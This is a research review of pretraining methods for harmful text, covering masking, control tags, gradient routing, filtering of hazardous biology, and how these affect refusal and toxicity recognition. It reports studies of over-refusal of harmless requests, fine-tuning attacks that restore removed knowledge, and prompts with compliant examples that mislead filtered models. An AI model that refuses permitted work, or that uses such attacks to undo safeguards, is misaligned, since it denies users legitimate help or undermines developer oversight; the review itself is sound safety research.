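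They then masked the loss on exactly the altered words, as if a perfect classifier had found them. This recovered none of the damage. GPT-2 became slightly worse than with no masking, and SmolLM2, a newer small model, stayed about the same. Masking also removed a tenth of the targets, which may be part of the reason. The researchers' main explanation is that plausible errors do more harm as context than as targets, and masking leaves them in the context.

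When the errors were random words instead of plausible ones, they did more harm as targets than as context. Masking might therefore help with obvious gibberish, but not with fluent, incorrect text, including much of what language models write. Deleting such text removes it as both target and context.

The researchers had more success with a flag, a learned list of numbers added to the input for each altered word. The model predicts a word before it receives that word as input, so the flag can influence only later predictions. It undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2, even though training still applied the ordinary loss to every word. A control tag works similarly but usually marks a whole sentence or document.

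### Tags written as scores or instructions

Korbak and colleagues' conditional training marks each sentence with a special token. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used ordinary words instead in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split their corpus into 2,000-token pieces and scored each for toxicity with the Perspective API. Their first method, MEDA, adds "toxicity: 0.5" before pieces scoring at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" before pieces scoring below 0.1. Their second, INST, adds an instruction or description, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:". Both methods leave some pieces untagged so that the model also learns to work without tags.

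The researchers compared these methods with a filter that replaced the most toxic 4.1% of pieces with non-toxic ones. The table shows the average change relative to ordinary training for models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Toxic generation is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. For the recognition tests, the researchers gave the model 32 labelled examples and had it judge, for instance, whether a post was offensive.

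| Measure | Filter | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic generation, no tag in the prompt | −17% | about −11% | about −7% |
| Toxic generation, non-toxic tag in the prompt | | −54% | −61% |
| Recognition (AUROC) | +2.5% | +1.4% | +1.3% |

Both methods reduced toxicity far more than the filter did when the prompt included the non-toxic tag, but less when it didn't. Tags are therefore useful mainly to a developer who controls how people run the model.

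The filtered models did slightly better at recognition than the tagged ones, except at 8.3 billion parameters, where recognition improved by 11.5% with the filter and 12.7% with INST. These results do not support the idea that tags preserve an ability that deletion destroys. In another comparison, deleting the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them lowered recognition by 8%. Such large changes in both directions suggest that the test is noisy, so it can't show whether filtering harms recognition.

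More detailed tags worked less well. Writing the exact score before each piece reduced the small model's toxic generation by only 7%, whereas the standard version of MEDA, which writes one of two values, reduced it by 36%.

A tag can come from a document's source instead of a toxicity classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with information about each document's source. Starting these models' text with Wikipedia's web address made it significantly less toxic, and the reduction was larger than for an ordinary model. Source tags avoid the classifier's mistakes about individual pages, but they can't distinguish a hateful post from a kind one on the same site.

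#### The objection to tags

Tags let the model train on every sentence at full weight, so it can still learn about slang, dialects and insults from toxic text. But it also learns to write toxic text, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic tag would make it do so. Wang and colleagues object that attackers can discover or manipulate control tags, especially if they can download the model.

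A perfectly fitted model can also write toxic text after the non-toxic tag if some of the training labels were wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 texts with the non-toxic tag is in fact toxic, and a user adds a prompt that is 1,000 times as common in toxic text as in other text. The two factors cancel, and the chance of a toxic continuation is about 50%. When a prompt is this much more common in toxic text, mislabelled text behind a tag has much the same effect as toxic text with a very low weight.

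Developers can combine tags with masking by removing the loss on the tag, a loss that Korbak and colleagues kept. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes marking unsafe text with a "quarantine" token during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, without training the model to write the token. After fine-tuning on risky advice, this model was much safer than one that had also learned to predict the token, and it kept slightly more general ability. The researchers do not know why. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes the same kind of masked tag for hazardous sentences. *Safety Pretraining* instead describes inserting a warning token at random places inside unsafe text.

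### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

Masking and tags leave what the model learned from harmful text spread throughout its parameters. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) is meant to concentrate that learning in one part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. The text still passes through the whole network, but the training program blocks or weakens its gradient outside the chosen part.

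The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned trees or forests, about a fifth of the total, as unwanted. When they labelled every unwanted story, filtering was the most resistant to later fine-tuning. When they labelled only some, routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after they fine-tuned the model on 64 stories about trees. Routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, in proportion to how much text they had routed.

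Filtering fails when labels are missing because an unlabelled story trains the whole network. Routing can do better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features about trees in the removable part of the network. Those features are also active on an unlabelled story about trees and help to predict it, so less error is left to train the rest of the network to do the same. Rathi and Radford compare this to safeguards that use the model's own representations instead of an external classifier.

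Two other results support this explanation. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to one internal dimension, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. Another method sent labelled and unlabelled stories through separate components, so the removable component never processed an unlabelled story. This method worked only when every unwanted story had a label.

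The method was less selective in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a chosen part of the model, then deleted that part. This initially raised the loss on ordinary web text more than the loss on virology (1.94 against 1.69). A short round of fine-tuning reversed most of the increase on ordinary text. After further training on two virology texts, the loss on virology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

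#### Selective gradient masking and noisy labels

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves some attention heads and neurons for unwanted knowledge. Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved parts. Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through with those parts switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally.

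To control the rate of labelling errors, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. With filtering, the unlabelled tokens would have had their full effect. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

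The researchers then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which deleted biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation ordinary training would need to match each model. Higher numbers mean the model lost more ability in a subject, which is the goal for biology but a drawback for everything else.

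| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters' numbers for other subjects are negative because the models used the freed computation to train on more text about those subjects. Shilov and colleagues emphasize that at any level of general ability, their model had less knowledge of biology than the filtered ones. But in the final models, the weak filter removed nearly as much knowledge of biology and did much less damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The extra removal is worth the extra damage only if a small remainder of knowledge is dangerous, which may be true of weapons but hardly of insults.

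The removal was about as hard to reverse as filtering. Restoring the lost biology knowledge through fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strict filter. It took 85 million tokens for the weak filter and 13 million for a method that removes knowledge after training.

#### Two models from one training run

Once the developer deletes the reserved parts, the model is meant to lack the same knowledge as one trained on filtered data, so it also loses the ability to recognize objectionable text. The advantage of routing is that it first produces a complete model, which the developer could keep for vetted researchers or content moderation while releasing the reduced version to the public.

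The standard settings of selective gradient masking are poorly suited to this, because even the complete model learned biology inefficiently, with a penalty of 85%. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% before removal but still 88% afterwards.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed GRAM for this purpose. The method adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. One training run replaced five separately filtered models. GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering when labels were complete, and far better when they were partial. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in tests with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

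Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, cautions that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the most advanced models, and that the evaluations measured next-token prediction, not practical tasks. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The same could be true of toxicity, because insults rely on ordinary vocabulary and an understanding of what hurts people, which a model also needs to be kind.

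## Refusal and hazardous knowledge after post-training

An assistant should decline to explain how to make a weapon and still answer a question about vaccines. A common objection to deleting hazardous text is that a model can't refuse what it doesn't understand. Rathi and Radford, who tested this objection, cite a 2021 essay by J. Wu for it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model that refuses only harmful requests must be able to tell them from harmless ones.
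2. To tell them apart, it must know something about the harm.
3. It gets this knowledge from harmful text in pretraining.
4. Post-training is too short to supply what pretraining left out.

If all four are true, a model trained on filtered data will comply with some harmful requests, refuse some harmless ones, or both.

To refuse selectively, a model must tell requests apart, which takes some knowledge of the harm but not necessarily knowledge of how to cause it. Most adults know that nerve gas kills people, and very few know how to make it. Knowing that it kills is enough to refuse the question "How do I make nerve gas?" A model can learn this from news reports, history books and arms treaties, so it doesn't need the technical papers that a filter for hazardous knowledge is meant to delete.

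Experiments are needed to determine whether post-training can fill the gaps. Developers already rely on post-training for most refusals. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a final model that learned from a separate safety model.

### Recognizing a request and fulfilling it

Some requests are harder to recognize as dangerous than the one about nerve gas. Suppose a user asks how to improve the yield of a reaction and identifies the product, a nerve agent, only by its systematic name. Only a model that knows a good deal of chemistry will notice. A model without that knowledge will probably try to help, but it won't know how to improve the yield. A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge needed to recognize a veiled request usually can't give a useful answer to it.

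Missing knowledge doesn't limit toxic output in the same way, because a model needs no special knowledge to write an insult. If it doesn't notice that a request is for abuse, it will probably write it well. Failing to recognize a request is therefore a bigger problem for toxic requests than for hazardous ones.

Some evidence suggests that the abilities to refuse and to produce harm are partly separate in trained models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed parameters involved in harmful answers from several models. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with safety training, this reduced harmfulness by 92% with a small loss of general usefulness, and the model refused more often. In the version without post-training, harmfulness fell by 48% with a similar loss of usefulness, and refusals became rarer. Refusal in the safety-trained model evidently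 did not depend on the parameters that produced the harmful answers. But both versions had presumably been pretrained on plenty of harmful text, so the experiment can't show that a model could learn to refuse without it.

### Medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Rathi and Radford tried to stop models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology and other subjects. They chose this test because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

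The study compared unfiltered training with three treatments of medical text. One deleted every document that a classifier flagged as medical. The other two acted on individual tokens. Loss masking left these tokens visible as context, while removal replaced them with a placeholder.

The researchers estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to match each filtered model's loss on medical articles. For the largest models, it would have needed about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation when the filter removed tokens, and about 1/30 when it deleted whole documents. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

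The figure of 7,000 is rough because it seems to depend on extending the trend line well past the data. The models in the series span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest budget would be smaller than any of them.

Document deletion had a smaller effect partly because it missed the medical passages in unflagged documents. When the researchers varied the thresholds for models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document deletion did at any given loss on medical text.

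Filtering also made the models worse at answering medical questions. Filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in other sciences and the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology. The researchers also had a language model judge the answers to common health questions. The token-filtered models' answers were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, according to the paper's text, although a chart caption puts the reduction at up to twentyfold.

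One of these questions was how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but gave salmonella as the cause. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, so it complied with the request but gave no useful information about botulism.

### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

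To test refusal, Rathi and Radford took the 1.8-billion-parameter models they had already trained to chat and fine-tuned them to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer general requests normally. The general requests came from the Alpaca dataset, from which the researchers had removed medical requests. They then counted refusals on new questions from both sets, and repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

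The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and answered general requests normally. The document-filtered model hardly learned to distinguish the two kinds of request, refusing general ones almost as often as medical ones.

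The model that had lost the most medical knowledge learned best to refuse medical questions, which is a clear counterexample to the argument that refusal needs knowledge. The result also doesn't support the idea that a softer treatment preserves refusal better than a harsher one. Masking, which still lets the model see medical text, left refusal about the same as without filtering, while the harsher token removal improved it.

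#### Familiar and unfamiliar tokens

Rathi and Radford's proposed explanation is that refusal was easy for the filtered models to learn. A model that has hardly ever processed medical words only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not, which it can do without learning what the words mean.

The explanation fits the difference between removal and masking. Removal replaced words such as "botulism" with a placeholder, so they are unfamiliar to the model when a user types them. Masking left the words in the context, where the model processed them many times, so they are about as familiar as any others.

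The reason the document-filtered model refused so many general requests is less clear. In a variant of the test where models refused with a single token instead of a sentence, it refused few general requests and lagged only slightly on medical ones. Its trouble in the main test may therefore have come as much from how it learned to write refusals as from difficulty recognizing medicine.

#### Limits of the refusal test

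A refusal rate can double only if it starts at 50% or less, so the unfiltered model must have answered at least about half of the medical questions even after being trained to refuse them. Developers' refusal training is usually far more extensive. With enough of it, the unfiltered model might refuse nearly every medical question, and the filtered model's advantage would disappear.

A model that refuses unfamiliar requests may also refuse harmless questions about rare subjects, such as how to tune a medieval instrument. The general requests in the test probably included few such questions, so they would not have revealed this kind of over-refusal.

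The test also treated all of medicine as forbidden. A developer who filters text about dangerous viruses still wants the model to explain how a vaccine works, so the model has to distinguish harmful from harmless questions within the same subject. Rathi and Radford tested this with linear probes on models of 61 million parameters. The filtered models separated medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model did. But the token-filtered models were substantially worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models at separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several forbidden subjects. They consider this acceptable because the model only has to refuse questions it has no answer to.

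That standard is reasonable for questions about making weapons, but it would be a poor one for medicine or for a chatbot that advises people who have received threats.

### Deleting dual-use biology

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. deleted text much closer to what developers worry about. Both measured their models' remaining knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Neither group tested refusal, so their results concern a model's ability to fulfil a dangerous request.

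O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. Their strong filter removed every document that their word list flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. Their weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it removed only documents that both the word list and a classifier flagged, or 4.96%. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

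The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, when guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a filter that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. The last column of the table shows how much of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing was lost with filtering.

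| Filter | Score without filtering | Score with filtering | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong | 43.2% | 34.7% | 47% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak | 43.2% | 33.9% | 51% |
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

The weak filter did at least as well as the strong one, although it deleted about half as many documents in the second stage. Using a classifier to keep harmless biology text therefore seems to reduce safety very little, at least late in training.

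The remaining scores may overstate what the filtered models know, since some of the advantage over guessing probably comes from test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, and the filtered models scored at chance. To rule out the possibility that the filtered models did worse because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained models on almost 99,000 documents containing such questions. Scores rose by about two points both with and without filtering, so the gap remained.

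Filtering preserved general abilities in both experiments. With the weak filter, the score on MMLU fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension rose slightly. Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code, and mixed results in mathematics. Stricter thresholds mainly lowered performance in chemistry and biology. In this setting, deletion did roughly what its supporters hope for. The main open question is whether a partial loss of knowledge, such as Anthropic's 33%, would meaningfully hinder someone trying to build a weapon.

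#### Later fine-tuning

Filtering's effect also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining on the missing subject as models whose existing knowledge had been suppressed after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened the post-training methods but did not bring the knowledge back in filtered models. Rathi and Radford likewise found filtering more durable than a leading method for removing knowledge after training, and the difference grew with model size.

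This protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to retrain a model a little could usually retrain it a lot, and that the harder part may be obtaining good text on the subject. In *DETER*, actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining made it many times harder to restore than filtering alone did. Giving text a low weight instead of removing it would probably make the knowledge easier to restore.

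#### Hazardous information in the prompt

Deletion doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did poorly when answering from memory but well when the prompt included the abstract. They had kept the general ability to read a scientific text and extract an answer from it.

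A filtered model that fails to recognize and refuse a veiled request will normally give a useless answer, but it may give a useful one if it has a search tool or an uploaded paper. The researchers note that a person who can search for such a paper could also read it without the model, so the added danger may be small when the answer is stated plainly in the paper. The danger would be greater if the model also explained the paper or combined it with others.

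One post-training method that did help was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models trained this way did poorly on the questions even with the abstract in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, though no combination withstood retraining and supplied documents used together.

A model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage when only its developer runs the model. The developer could give vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold the database from everyone else. The model would then be useful to vaccine researchers without storing the sensitive knowledge in its parameters.

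### Filtering, rewriting and refusal data

The best-known evidence that deletion harms refusal comes from *Safety Pretraining*. The researchers used classifiers to score web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. Their categories of harm went beyond hazardous knowledge and included harassment, fraud, hacking and sexual content.

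They treated harmful text in four ways besides deleting it:

- A language model rewrote text with scores from 1 to 3 to explain the subject safely. A page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and gives a reason.
- The researchers turned these dialogues into educational articles, which they call moral education.
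- They added a warning tag to unsafe text. When the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The researchers then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to erode refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards, and their average scores on nine tests of general ability where the paper gives them. Each of the last three rows adds to the data in the row above.

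| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All text, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% | |
| With moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Adding the tags and the search procedure brought compliance down to about 8%. Using tags only in fine-tuning left it at about 30%.

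Filtering alone made the model five percentage points worse at maintaining its refusals through an unrelated round of fine-tuning. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The result is some evidence that refusal needs knowledge, but how well refusals survive further training is different from whether a model can learn them. Right after safety tuning, the model trained on unaltered text and the one trained on the full safety mixture both complied with almost no harmful requests.

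Adding text produced the larger changes in the table. Rewriting lowered compliance by ten points compared with deletion, and the refusal dialogues and moral education lowered it by almost 14 more. The added text discusses harm or shows someone declining to take part in it, but is not itself harmful. The ablation therefore supports the claim that a model must learn about harm somehow, but undermines the premise that it must do so from harmful text.

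It also suggests that a low weight could gain little here. If keeping the original harmful text at a weight of 0.2 gave a result between those of deletion and full weight, compliance would be between 38.8% and 43.8%. *Safety Pretraining* did not test this, and the true result could lie outside that range, as it did for some of Li and colleagues' 4chan mixtures after DPO. Rewriting the milder text did better than either deletion or full weight.

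Rewriting does not always work as well. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false information, hoping to make their filtered models harder to retrain. They found no convincing benefit, and in several tests the false papers improved the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the papers familiarized the models with the subject's vocabulary and helped them guess. Rewritten text can teach an attitude towards a subject without being very precise, but it is apparently hard to write about a subject at length without teaching something about it.

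#### A second test of the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues retested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering gave little protection against fine-tuning and made the model much easier to mislead with prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Two groups, using different tests, have now found that deleting generally harmful text can weaken a model's refusals. But both results come from the same small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that they apply to large ones.

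### Timing and over-refusal

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data to test whether it matters when a model is first exposed to harmful subjects. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on safe text until the researchers added the rewritten text and refusal dialogues, which they did at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They ran the series both with and without warning tags.

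With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, and the safest were those for which the added material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, the safest model was the one trained on the added material from the beginning. Introducing the material earlier also made safe and harmful text easier to separate with a linear probe.

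Over-refusal followed a similar pattern. The researchers gave the models harmless requests from Alpaca and found that the earlier the extra material was added, the more often the models complied. This fits the prediction that a model that knows more about harm should be better at recognizing harmless requests. The refusal dialogues could easily have taught the models to refuse too much instead.

*Safety Pretraining* is less consistent on over-refusal. It reports that its full safety mixture made the model more helpful than ordinary pretraining did on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but its introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal. Any increase is probably small, but the paper doesn't settle whether there is one.

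Sam and colleagues did not include a model trained on the original harmful text without tags or rewriting. They therefore compared deletion with added explanations of harm, and their results provide little evidence about keeping raw text at any weight.

Sam and colleagues' finding that a delay can help doesn't mean that a developer can postpone filtering. Their delayed models trained on safe text from the start, so the delay applied only to the material added later. Rathi and Radford also varied the timing, using loss masking on medical tokens, and found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made masking about ten times less effective.

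### Why deletion helps in some experiments and hurts in others

The type of harm explains much of the disagreement, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected when they distinguished precise knowledge from tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judges that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tries to shape a model's tendencies by adding synthetic documents to the training data, which does not obviously require filtering the rest.

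Rathi and Radford add a reason why filtering should weaken recognition of toxic text but not of medical questions. Their filter made medical words unfamiliar, so the model could spot a medical question by its vocabulary. No filter could do this for abuse, because text without toxicity still contains "go", "back", "where" and "from" millions of times. A model can recognize an insult made of these words only from how they fit together. Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering weakened the recognition of toxic posts is therefore compatible with better refusal of medical questions.

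The choice of measure accounts for another part. Suppose an unfiltered model receives 100 requests for hazardous information, refuses 90 and answers six of the other ten correctly. A filtered model refuses only 80 but answers just one of the other 20 correctly. The filtered model complies twice as often, which makes it worse by the measure used in *Safety Pretraining*, but it gives dangerous information to one person instead of six. If the requests had been for insults, nearly all the answers would have been usable, and the filtered model would have been worse by both measures.

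The results also depend on whether the treatment acts on documents or tokens. The experiments in which filtering hurt refusal or recognition mostly deleted whole documents, and document deletion was also what did badly in the refusal test on medicine. Acting on tokens seems to work better for both toxic text and medicine. For toxic text, Wang and colleagues found that masking the loss improved recognition. For medicine, masking the loss kept refusal close to the unfiltered level, and only hiding the tokens from the model improved it. Hiding tokens would hardly help with insults, which consist mostly of ordinary words.

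None of these experiments gave harmful text a weight between 0 and 1. If refusal of hazardous questions depends on unfamiliar vocabulary, a weight of 0.1 could be worse than either extreme. The model would see the technical words often enough for them to become familiar, losing the advantage of token removal, and would still learn part of what the developer wanted to withhold. For harassment and similar harms, where deletion did seem to weaken refusals, a low weight could in principle be more useful. It would still need to be compared with rewritten text and refusal dialogues, which lowered compliance much more than the original text did.

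## Running the comparison and choosing a treatment

A developer who wants to know how giving harmful text a weight of 0.2 affects a model will have to run the experiment, since published experiments barely address the question. The main difficulty is changing only the treatment. Korbak and colleagues' comparison also changed the unit of text and the number of updates, so it was not a fair test of low weights.

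### The arms

Each version of the training run, or arm, should use the same classifier scores, threshold and unit of text. Sentences are a convenient unit because every treatment can act on them. The developer makes one list of flagged sentences and trains a model on each version of the corpus.

| Arm | Flagged sentences | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | Ordinary loss | Baseline |
| Deletion | Absent | Effect of losing the text |
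| Random deletion | Ordinary loss, but an equal amount of other text is absent | Effect of having less text |
| Loss weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 | In context, with a smaller loss | Whether recognition and toxic generation fall at different rates |
| Sampling weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 | Each present with that probability | Whether the model needs to see every example |
| Loss masking | In context, with no loss | Value of the text as context alone |
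| Control tags | Ordinary loss, after a tag | Value of the classifier's labels |

Both series of weights start from full data, but the loss weights end at masking, where a sentence still serves as context for the next one, and the sampling weights end at deletion, where the sentence is absent. Comparing a loss weight of 0.2 only with deletion would therefore change the loss and the context at once.

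The random deletions should match the flagged sentences in source and length. If the flagged sentences come from forums and the random ones from recipes, the two arms will also differ in how much forum text they contain.

Eleven arms with three random seeds each make 33 runs, which may still be too few. If runs of the same arm vary with a standard deviation of one AUROC point (on a scale of 100), the difference between two arms' means has a standard error of √(2/3), or about 0.8 points. When Longpre and colleagues deleted every document scoring above 0.5, recognition fell by about 1.6 points, which would be only about two standard errors here.

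Developers can save computation by starting all the arms from the same partly trained model. *Apertus* tested candidate datasets this way, changing part of the data for the last 100 billion tokens of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training. This method is reasonable for a first look at toxic text, but it would be misleading for hazardous knowledge because the shared starting model would already have learned some of it.

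Very small models may not be informative either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing changes on models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the parameters a model uses for any one token) and reports that those below 500 million gave little signal.

### What to hold fixed

Deleting text leaves fewer tokens to train on, and the developer has to decide whether to replace them. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, of which 5 billion are flagged and the other 95 billion are called clean.

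| Design | Full data | Deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total tokens, gap filled with new clean text | 95 clean + 5 flagged | 100 clean | 95 clean + 5 flagged |
| Same clean tokens in full data and deletion, gap left open | 95 clean + 5 flagged | 95 clean | 90 clean + 5 flagged |

Holding total tokens fixed shows which treatment gives the best model for a given length of training. Chen and colleagues did this by drawing the filtered data from a larger pool. This design can't separate the effect of losing flagged text from the effect of gaining clean text. Random deletion is also pointless with it, because it only replaces some clean text with other clean text.

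Training the full-data and targeted-deletion models on the same clean tokens shows what the flagged text adds, but the full-data model trains for about 5% longer. Random deletion controls for this difference because it leaves 95 billion tokens, the same number as targeted deletion. Any difference between the two deletion models comes from the kind of text removed.

Holding compute fixed is nearly the same as holding total tokens fixed, since a model needs about the same computation for every token. Tags count toward that total, so under a fixed budget the tagged model trains on less text. Adding a one-token tag to every 25-token sentence, for example, makes the corpus 4% longer. A strict comparison would also count the compute used to run the classifier in every arm except full data and random deletion.

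If the developer has no new text to replace what was removed, training repeats some of the remaining text. This hardly matters after a 5% cut. After a 39% cut, like the strictest one Longpre and colleagues made to C4, a training run as long as the original corpus goes through the remaining text 1.6 times.

A short pilot run can hide this drawback because it never runs out of text. Beam's developers therefore shrink the available data in proportion to the length of the pilot. If the final run will make two passes through 5 trillion tokens, a pilot of 100 billion should draw on only 50 billion. Deleting 39% of those leaves 30.5 billion, so the pilot makes 3.3 passes, as the final run would.

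The same report describes a useful way to express a treatment's cost in general ability. The developers train baseline models with different amounts of compute C and fit a curve to their losses:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

If a treated model reaches loss L with compute C, its compute efficiency is the compute the baseline would need for the same loss, divided by C:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

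A value of 0.9 means that the treatment wasted a tenth of the compute. Beam's developers treat changes of less than 5% as noise. The loss should be measured on clean text, because the developer may want a higher loss on toxic text.

### Tuning every arm equally

Using the same learning rate for every arm can favour one of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, but the deduplicated version gave better results when the rate was slightly higher.

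Earlier work concludes that researchers should compare datasets using the best training settings for each. In practice, the developer should try the same number of learning rates in every arm and choose the one that gives the lowest loss on clean text. Choosing by toxicity would favor whichever arm had the luckiest run.

In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, rankings were fairly stable across batch sizes, but very large batches probably ruined the reweighted models in the toxicity experiment. The developer should try the same batch sizes in every arm and report the number of updates.

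Wang, Wu and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, which is to train the small models with a tiny learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this made the small model's ranking agree almost perfectly with that of a tuned model with a billion parameters (a rank correlation above 0.95). However, it is a poor way to test intermediate weights. With a tiny learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the validation loss by approximately

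$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta \sum_i w_i \,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

The result is linear in the weights, so a weight of 0.5 gives a result halfway between the results for 0 and 1. The very small learning rate suppresses the curvature that could make recognition and toxic generation respond differently to an intermediate weight.

### Measuring recognition

A linear probe doesn't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects, so the developer should also ask the model about each comment and check whether its answers match the probe's predictions.

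Fine-tuning a classifier for as long as Longpre and colleagues did can hide differences from pretraining. Fine-tuning each model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples would be more informative. If the model pretrained with the objectionable text removed is far behind at 100 examples but level at 10,000, removal did some damage, but labelled data can repair it.

A direct question tests whether a model can use the information it has, but small models often misinterpret the task. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) reports that the chat version of OLMo-1B scored below chance on one hate-speech test with all ten prompts, with an AUROC of 0.357. Reversing its answers would have given 0.643, so the model had some relevant information but applied it in the wrong direction.

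The test posts may also be in the training data. The same paper found that between 34% and 60% of the test texts in three hate-speech datasets occur, in whole or in part, in Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo. The full-data model would then have been trained on test posts of both kinds. Deletion would remove many of the hateful posts and leave the harmless ones, so the filtered model could recognize hateful posts by their unfamiliarity. The developer should drop the overlapping posts from the test or report results on them separately.

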